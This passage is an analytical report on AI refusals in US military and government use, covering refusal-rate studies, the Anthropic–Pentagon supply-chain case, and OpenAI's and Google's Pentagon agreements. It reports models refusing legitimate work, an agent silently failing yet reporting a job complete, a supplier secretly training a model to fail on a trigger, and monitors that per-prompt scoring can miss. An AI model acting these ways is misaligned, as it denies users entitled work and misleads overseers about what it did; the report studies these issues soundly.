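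Students' claims of authority probably caused most of the difference in refusal rates. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the claim, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They ran this test because students might have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something sensitive, which could also have explained the difference. Judging from the published rates, only about 120 to 150 requests contained such a claim, so the exact figures are uncertain.

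*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) similarly found that four small open-weight models refused more often when prompts included claims of authority the models could not verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The paper predicts similar problems in military use.

This behaviour is not as foolish as it looks. Jailbreakers often pretend to be security researchers, while many honest users never think of explaining themselves. About 6% of the students' requests contained a claim of authority. Suppose that 24% of attackers' requests do, and that one request in 100 comes from an attacker. Among the requests with a claim, the attackers' share is then

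0.01 × 0.24 / (0.01 × 0.24 + 0.99 × 0.06) ≈ 3.9%.

After the claim, the user is almost four times as likely to be an attacker, so a more cautious reply makes sense on a public service. On a closed army network with hardly any attackers, the same caution only deprives legitimate users of answers.

Newer models react in different ways when told why a user is asking, but none of the reactions is much use to an honest operator. *CyberDualEval* added short explanations to its requests, such as that the user was working on a lab assignment or testing a client's security. They made almost no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the lab assignment explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 complied correctly less often (37.0% instead of 53.4%) and was no better at refusing what it should refuse. The same explanation made GPT-5.6 Terra more useful to a dishonest operator, cutting its correct refusals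 from 54.5% to 20.8% without making it more helpful on legitimate requests.

An instruction from the operator may work better than a claim from the user, but the results so far are uneven. Weidener and colleagues tried four wordings of the standing instruction on five models. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. If a filter outside the model causes Anthropic's refusals, explaining the situation to the model should have little effect. Anyone could copy the wording that swayed the other models. Some developers now verify cyber defenders before giving them fuller access, so they don't have to rely on the defenders' own claims.

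Refusals will matter more as armed forces and network defenders hand whole jobs to AI agents. A person can rephrase a refused question or look up the answer elsewhere, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. In their data, the models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack. If refusals were independent and the agent did not retry, an agent that needed to make one request of each kind would have both requests accepted about 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562).

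### Refused prompts at the CDC

Over-refusal has already affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and Claude refused some of its prompts. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies.

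After Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to adjust the CDC's access to suit the agency's mission and expertise. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against the company. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The order does not give the content of the prompts, the number Claude refused, the time the repair took or the constraint responsible. Commercial Claude has both trained limits and safeguards that monitor activity and can intervene, and either could have stopped a question about a dangerous virus. Anthropic's work with outside partners suggests a change to the CDC's access rather than a retrained model, and the biology results from Weidener and colleagues also point to a filter. If so, the repair was possible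 because the CDC was a known customer using a service that Anthropic and its partners could adjust.

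## Claude Gov and the Pentagon: training, monitoring and contract

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025. A year later Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two restrictions on military use. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The case files show in unusual detail which limits the company had put in the model, which in the surrounding software and which only in the contract.

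### Three layers in two versions of Claude

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California: its training, software that monitors its use in real time, and a usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. Claude Gov had looser versions of all three:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
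|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some tasks and weighs others against a set of principles | Separate models, which Anthropic said refuse less often when handling classified material |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general list of banned uses | A shorter list, which always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

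Outsiders know least about the training. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes two kinds. Anthropic has disabled Claude for certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow its constitution, whose principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Refusals that come from weighing principles are harder to predict than refusals of named tasks, so an officer planning an operation has more reason to worry about them.

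Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 for its general-access models, and noted that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the document which of its principles apply to Claude Gov or what the model will refuse to do for the Pentagon.

When a prompt scored high, Claude Gov's monitor made a record but did not stop the prompt. The record presumably stayed with the government or the companies that host the model for it.

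The two bans therefore rested on the contract alone. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search the phone records of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. The rest of the policy was permissive and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

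At first the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From the January memo to the designations

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses", under which a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated over the bans by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

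On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule in his memorandum on AI strategy, telling officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The instruction came under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. Any concession to Anthropic would now have been an exception to Hegseth's own policy, which probably made a compromise harder.

Amodei mostly answered with technical arguments. On 15 January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

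An overseas operation made the dispute worse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a software company that supports the Pentagon. The California file does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

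Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because invoking the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

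Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. The government later conceded that no law gave him the power to forbid that.

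Hegseth issued the formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The government's reasoning in the California file comes entirely from a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael was also still negotiating with the company he was assessing, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

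### The argument over the two bans

Anthropic's reasons for the two bans are quite different. It objects to autonomous warfare because it considers Claude not reliable enough. Language models make mistakes, and a mistake by a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill people before anyone notices. The company that trained a model may also know more than a customer does about the model's failures.

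The concern about surveillance is that Claude would be too good at it. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in ways that existing law was not written to address. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst needs two working days to build a profile of one person from records that the government may lawfully buy. That is about 110 profiles a year. If a model needs one minute, a thousand copies running day and night could profile 340 million people in under eight months. A law can permit profiling on both scales even though lawmakers only had to consider the smaller one.

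The Pentagon's main argument is about who has the authority to decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made this argument most clearly in the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

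This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a company that sets two limits this year could set ten next year. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If this account is right, the arrangement was unworkable, because an air-defence crew may have less than a minute, and DJI took up to an hour to unlock a drone for a surveyor. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

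The authority argument gives weaker support to "all lawful uses". Much of the US restriction on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore lets the Pentagon loosen some of the most important limits without asking its supplier or Congress. The same standard does little to limit surveillance if the law does not yet restrict it.

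But Anthropic's reliability argument supports only a temporary ban. If a later model passed realistic tests, the company would need another reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. It gave one when it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. A customer can reasonably trust a supplier's assessment of its product's abilities without accepting its views on how the product should be used.

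A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose among them. Fear of a supplier's veto is therefore a good reason to end a contract but a much weaker reason to punish the supplier. The government answered that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that contractors had built on it. That gap is real, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors and that nobody had explained why those rules were inadequate.

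### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The designation depended at first on a technical claim in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that this was reasonably likely.

Anthropic's evidence to the contrary went unchallenged. The company hands over a finished model and then has no way to reach it:

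- The model's weights do not change after deployment, and Anthropic cannot alter them or shut the model down.
- Anthropic cannot update a model as other companies update software. It has to train a new one to replace the old one.
- The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, with prompts that imitate real tasks.

Anthropic therefore had far less control over Claude Gov than SpaceX has over a Starlink terminal. By 24 March Michael had dropped the claim about interference during an operation. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to fail at tasks the company disapproved of.

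Testing can rule out part of that risk. If a model refuses a share *q* of the tasks of some kind, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no refusal is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 300 tests, a refusal rate of 1% goes unnoticed only about 5% of the time, but a rate of 0.1% does so about 74% of the time. The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If a developer trained a model to fail only when a certain country's name appeared, and no test included that name, even a million tests would not reveal the failure.

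The Pentagon's fear was not absurd, but it applied equally to every other supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon distrusted it, mainly because of Anthropic's public criticism.

The two courts also viewed future models differently. Lin reasoned that there was no emergency because the Pentagon decides whether to install each new version. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas thought this did little to reassure the Pentagon, because everyone knew it would need a new model within three months and that model would be totally different (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Both points are right, since the Pentagon can reject any new version but will soon be using an old model if it keeps doing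 so.

### "An adversary" and "any person"

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, and the second sends such disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit. The definitions of a supply-chain risk look almost identical:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do to the system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
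| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Under both laws, the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

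Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks. She held that a company is not an adversary for openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His letters to Congress were supposed to discuss less intrusive measures but did not mention any. On the constitutional questions, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included the fact that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, although Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years.

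The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. In September Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's whole challenge. The majority's reasoning about the model went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things.
2. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it, and the word does not require a bad motive.
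3. Training a model to refuse therefore manipulates its design and operation.
4. Claude had refused tasks that government users asked for, and the argument over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed.
5. Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to act.

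Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but RedState quotes his conclusion that manipulation was a "certainty", not just a risk, because the company does it openly. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because § 3252 is worded differently. That resolves the difference over definitions, but the two courts still disagree about why the government acted. Katsas found that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin found that the government would not have gone so far without the public criticism.

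Whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive is a close question. Words in a list usually take some of their meaning from the words around them, and "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both suggest an enemy. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which suggests it did not mean the word to cover the rest. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the court also relied on the second list, where "manipulate" comes after words that need not imply bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show what threats it had in mind.

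The fifth step is the least secure. Anthropic can train a ban into a model, as any developer can, but there is little evidence that it would do so for these two bans, because it had left them in the contract for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude Gov. The majority relied on what the company had done elsewhere. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. None of those is autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, as it did at the CDC. The refusals show that Claude's training could obstruct government work by accident, which is a good reason for careful testing, but they are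 weaker evidence that Anthropic would obstruct it on purpose.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her written opinion, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), reports that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the opposite of her argument.

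### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, conflicts with the court's earlier cases on due process, and ignores evidence of retaliation. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's rules on notice.

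A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition of "manipulate" would apply to any company that supplies AI models to the government.

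Courts seldom grant these requests, but on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this one would probably succeed. Since 2018, the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Predictions about this dispute have a mixed record. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation political theatre that would not stick in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, but half of the designation has stuck so far.

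The § 4713 designation remains in force while the request is pending. Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the wider orders of 27 February but does not return it to the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Limits in the weights and limits on paper

If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a trained constraint can expose a supplier to exclusion even when the supplier discloses it and means well. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's definition of manipulation also covers OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 refused far more of the veterans' questions in the EdgeRunner study than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did.

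A supplier's remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be available. Whether that requirement is met depends largely on the secretary's judgment, which the majority was reluctant to question. In practice, a supplier's legal risk may depend less on how often its model refuses than on whether the supplier has quarrelled with the Pentagon.

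A ban that exists only in a contract does not change how the model works, so the ban alone is hard to describe as manipulation. But the majority treated Anthropic's contract terms as a sign of what it might train into the next model. Moving a limit from the weights to the contract may therefore not be enough to protect a supplier. The supplier might also have to promise not to train the limit into the model, and let the customer test for it. For example, Anthropic could have promised that Claude Gov would not refuse certain listed tasks, with the Pentagon keeping the old version if a new one failed its tests. Such a clause could have addressed the Pentagon's stated fear, and would have been less intrusive than a ban on the company's products.

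The ruling gives developers a reason to train fewer refusals into the models they sell to the government. It does not require them to change the models they sell to everyone else, and a developer that already builds a separate government version can fairly easily train that version to refuse less. But a model with few refusals is more useful to anyone who steals it.

Training would have been a poor place to enforce Anthropic's two bans anyway, because the model's input usually doesn't include the facts that determine whether a use breaks them. Surveillance becomes mass surveillance through its scale, but if each request arrives separately, a request to summarise one person's messages looks the same whether the analyst has one suspect or ten million. Autonomous warfare depends on whether a person approves the shot, but a model that labels an object in an image as a missile launcher produces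 the same label whether an officer reads it or a weapon acts on it at once. Training Claude to refuse such requests would mean refusing ordinary intelligence work, much as training it to refuse phishing would mean refusing ordinary emails.

A contract can state both bans precisely, and the parties can amend it without retraining the model. Another advantage is that it will never stop a weapon in the middle of an operation. But a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses the model cannot tell whether the customer complies.

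Of the three layers, monitoring was best placed to detect a breach, because software that processes every prompt can count them. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read. Access to those scores would have let the Pentagon's inspector general check independently whether the bans were being followed, without giving Anthropic any power over operations. The scores might have needed some redesign, because scoring each prompt separately can miss a programme made up of ten million harmless-looking prompts.

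## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: limits placed in the deployment system

Late on 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. Hegseth had announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk hours earlier. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI published some of the terms the next day and added to them on 2 March.

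OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four protections. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and updates a *safety stack*, its name for the classifiers, monitors and other safeguards around the models. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government, and the contract limits how the models may be used. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training, so some refusals remain in the weights.

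OpenAI claimed that placing limits in the deployment system gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. It said other laboratories had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record on Claude Gov supports part of this claim, because Anthropic's two bans rested on the contract alone. But that contract banned both uses outright. OpenAI's published contract has weaker wording, so its red lines depend more on the safety stack and the staff.

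### Three red lines and what the contract permits

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused, and then sets some limits. They are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases where no rule requires human control |
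| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | No taking over of decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Surveillance that picks up Americans without aiming at them |

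The weapons clause adds the least, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The published clause does not stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model to direct a weapon that has passed the Directive's reviews, unless another rule requires human control.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons before deployment gives the Directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions department policy without a date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause changes with the policy. That could soon matter, because the president ordered a revision of the policy in June.

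The surveillance terms improved most in March. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which did not rule out personal data bought from brokers. The March addition explicitly covers purchased data, so it forbids some surveillance that the law may allow. This answers much of Amodei's argument about gaps in existing law. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. However, the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so a programme that monitors foreigners might still collect Americans' messages incidentally.

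The full contract is not public. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets and left the public to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth. The unpublished terms may be stricter than the published ones. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

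### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons in any case, because such weapons would require edge deployment.

This is a good argument about steering. If a craft flies at 40 m/s and an answer from the cloud takes half a second to arrive, the craft moves 20 m in the meantime, which is too far for a final correction towards a moving truck. An enemy may also jam the connection. DroneDJ (2026) makes the same point about swarms, in which each drone needs substantial computing power on board because interference can cut it off from the others.

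Choosing a target can happen much earlier, when half a second hardly matters:

| Distance to the target | Time left at 40 m/s | Share of that time one answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 100% |
| 200 m | 5 s | 10% |
| 2 km | 50 s | 1% |
| 10 km | 250 s | 0.2% |

With the craft still 10 km away, a model in a data centre could examine its pictures, choose a vehicle and send back the vehicle's position with minutes to spare. Even if the model took ten seconds, the craft would travel only 400 m in that time. A much simpler program on board, perhaps from another supplier, could then follow the vehicle and steer the craft into it, so the connection would have to last only until the model had chosen. Some weapons do not need a radio link, since a gun that defends an air base could be connected to a data centre by cable.

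The Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the computer is. The cloud-only rule therefore prohibits running an OpenAI model on board a weapon, but a weapon could still use one over a network. The rule is still valuable, because OpenAI could not monitor or update a copy on a disconnected drone. But it does not justify OpenAI's confidence that cloud deployment "would not permit" fully autonomous weapons.

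A Pentagon contest shows how a language model could help run a weapon from a distance. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for technology that would make it easy for troops to direct swarms of drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). OpenAI joined with two of the companies selected to compete. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ describes this part as "mission control" in a bid led by Applied Intuition. The accounts agree, but they all rely on Bloomberg's reporting.

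Translating a commander's orders for drones is a more limited job than choosing targets, but it can still affect who dies. If a commander says "search the eastern road and hit any armoured vehicles", the language model turns that into an area, a search pattern and a description of the target. The drones' own software then finds the vehicles, without the language model selecting any of them. But if the model marks the wrong road, the drones may attack the wrong people.

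OpenAI's published terms would probably allow such a translator, because it could run in the cloud and does not direct the drones "independently". The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted generative AI limited to translation because they worried about putting it in charge of the drones' behaviour. AI companies disagreed about whether to take part. Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was still negotiating its red lines.

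### What OpenAI can see on a classified network

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Anthropic had no way to do this. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, the company should be able to learn more than Anthropic could about how the Pentagon uses its models.

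The safety stack would have the best chance of detecting mass surveillance, because software can count requests across a whole office. Use in weapons is harder to detect, since a single request does not show whether a person or a weapon will act on the answer. The safety stack could look for indirect signs, such as requests that arrive every half second all night, faster than anyone could read the replies. Without such signs, somebody has to find out what the model's output is connected to.

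The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February that provides for OpenAI engineers in military commands, including settings that support combat. These cleared engineers may learn a great deal that a classifier cannot, but their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system, not to inspect how they use it. The published terms do not specify whether the engineers can stop a use they object to.

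The number of prompts could also be a problem. Suppose 100,000 people on a classified network each send ten prompts a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, roughly the rate at which Wybitul says Anthropic's filters wrongly refuse requests. That makes 5,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 417 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. If the classifier blocked flagged prompts automatically instead, 5,000 lawful requests would fail each day. The real rate could be higher, because intelligence analysts routinely write about attacks and weapons.

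In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security partnerships, in which it accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It also said that government oversight officials should be able to examine high-risk deployments, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them.

Such officials could provide a more independent check than OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping the Pentagon as a customer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that another part of the contracts, under which the AI companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, was a conflict of interest.

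### When a classifier blocks a lawful order

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, while the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. The published terms don't settle what happens when the two conflict. If a classifier blocked an officer's request for help with a lawful strike, then by OpenAI's account the company would decide whether to change the classifier. That would give OpenAI something close to the veto that Hegseth had said no supplier would have.

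Tech Policy Press asked how the administration could accept restrictions from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic, when OpenAI had even stronger tools to enforce them. One possible answer is that OpenAI's contract mostly defines its limits by reference to law and policy, so the Pentagon did not have to accept many of the company's own limits. Another is that the unpublished terms narrow OpenAI's discretion. The "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment might explain this, but the government redacted all of it.

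OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system. This control also creates the risk that Michael at first attributed to Anthropic, that a supplier could change how its system behaves during an operation. An update that works well on most requests might block one that a unit relies on. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by testing each update first, but then OpenAI would no longer fully control when a new safeguard takes effect.

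*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract clause in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". A military buyer has reason to want this, since GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions in the EdgeRunner study. Such a clause would cover both classifiers and trained refusals, because a refusal rate includes every refusal the user receives, whatever produced it.

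Whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause is disputed. The clause appears in a version of the contract called P00003, and a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that the released version was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's denial is fairly credible because it is specific and the full contract would quickly expose it if it were false. But even a rejected draft shows that the Pentagon wanted both control over how it used the model and a model that refused less.

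### Google and xAI

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and that Google said it had amended its existing contract. According to a Reuters report on 97.9 WEVE's website, which cites the news site The Information, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

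The agreement apparently also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. However, eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai in protest against classified military work.

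Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's "full discretion" with a reported term in Google's deal that lets the Pentagon ask for changes to the filters. A source confirmed to Axios that the Pentagon may use Google's model for all lawful purposes, but the term about filters rests on The Information's report. If that report is right, both companies put limits in the deployment system, but OpenAI keeps control of them while Google gives it to the Pentagon. An officer whose order was blocked would be better off under Google's terms, because Google would have to help. Those terms restrain the Pentagon much less, since it can ask for the filter to be loosened, and it is unclear whether Google could refuse.

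Reliable information about xAI is scarcer. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes xAI's terms as similar to Google's, but it puts OpenAI's in the same group, so the comparison is too rough to show who controls xAI's filters. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents released about xAI or Google, but it was still waiting for the contracts that cover their classified work, which could contain one.

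### A proposed ban on refusals

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed a new clause for its contracts. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The clause would also have overridden suppliers' terms of service, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

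Gibson Dunn (2026), another law firm, noted that the draft clause did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights, which suggests that GSA was aiming at filters. A supplier might have had to switch off a classifier but been allowed to keep a trained refusal of the same request. Customers often can't tell the two apart from the reply alone, so GSA would have had trouble enforcing the rule. The rule would also have given suppliers a reason to move limits from filters into training, where legitimate users have the most trouble getting them changed. Six months later, the D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation, which gives suppliers a reason to do the opposite.

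Industry strongly opposed the draft, and GSA withdrew much of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the June version dropped the licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

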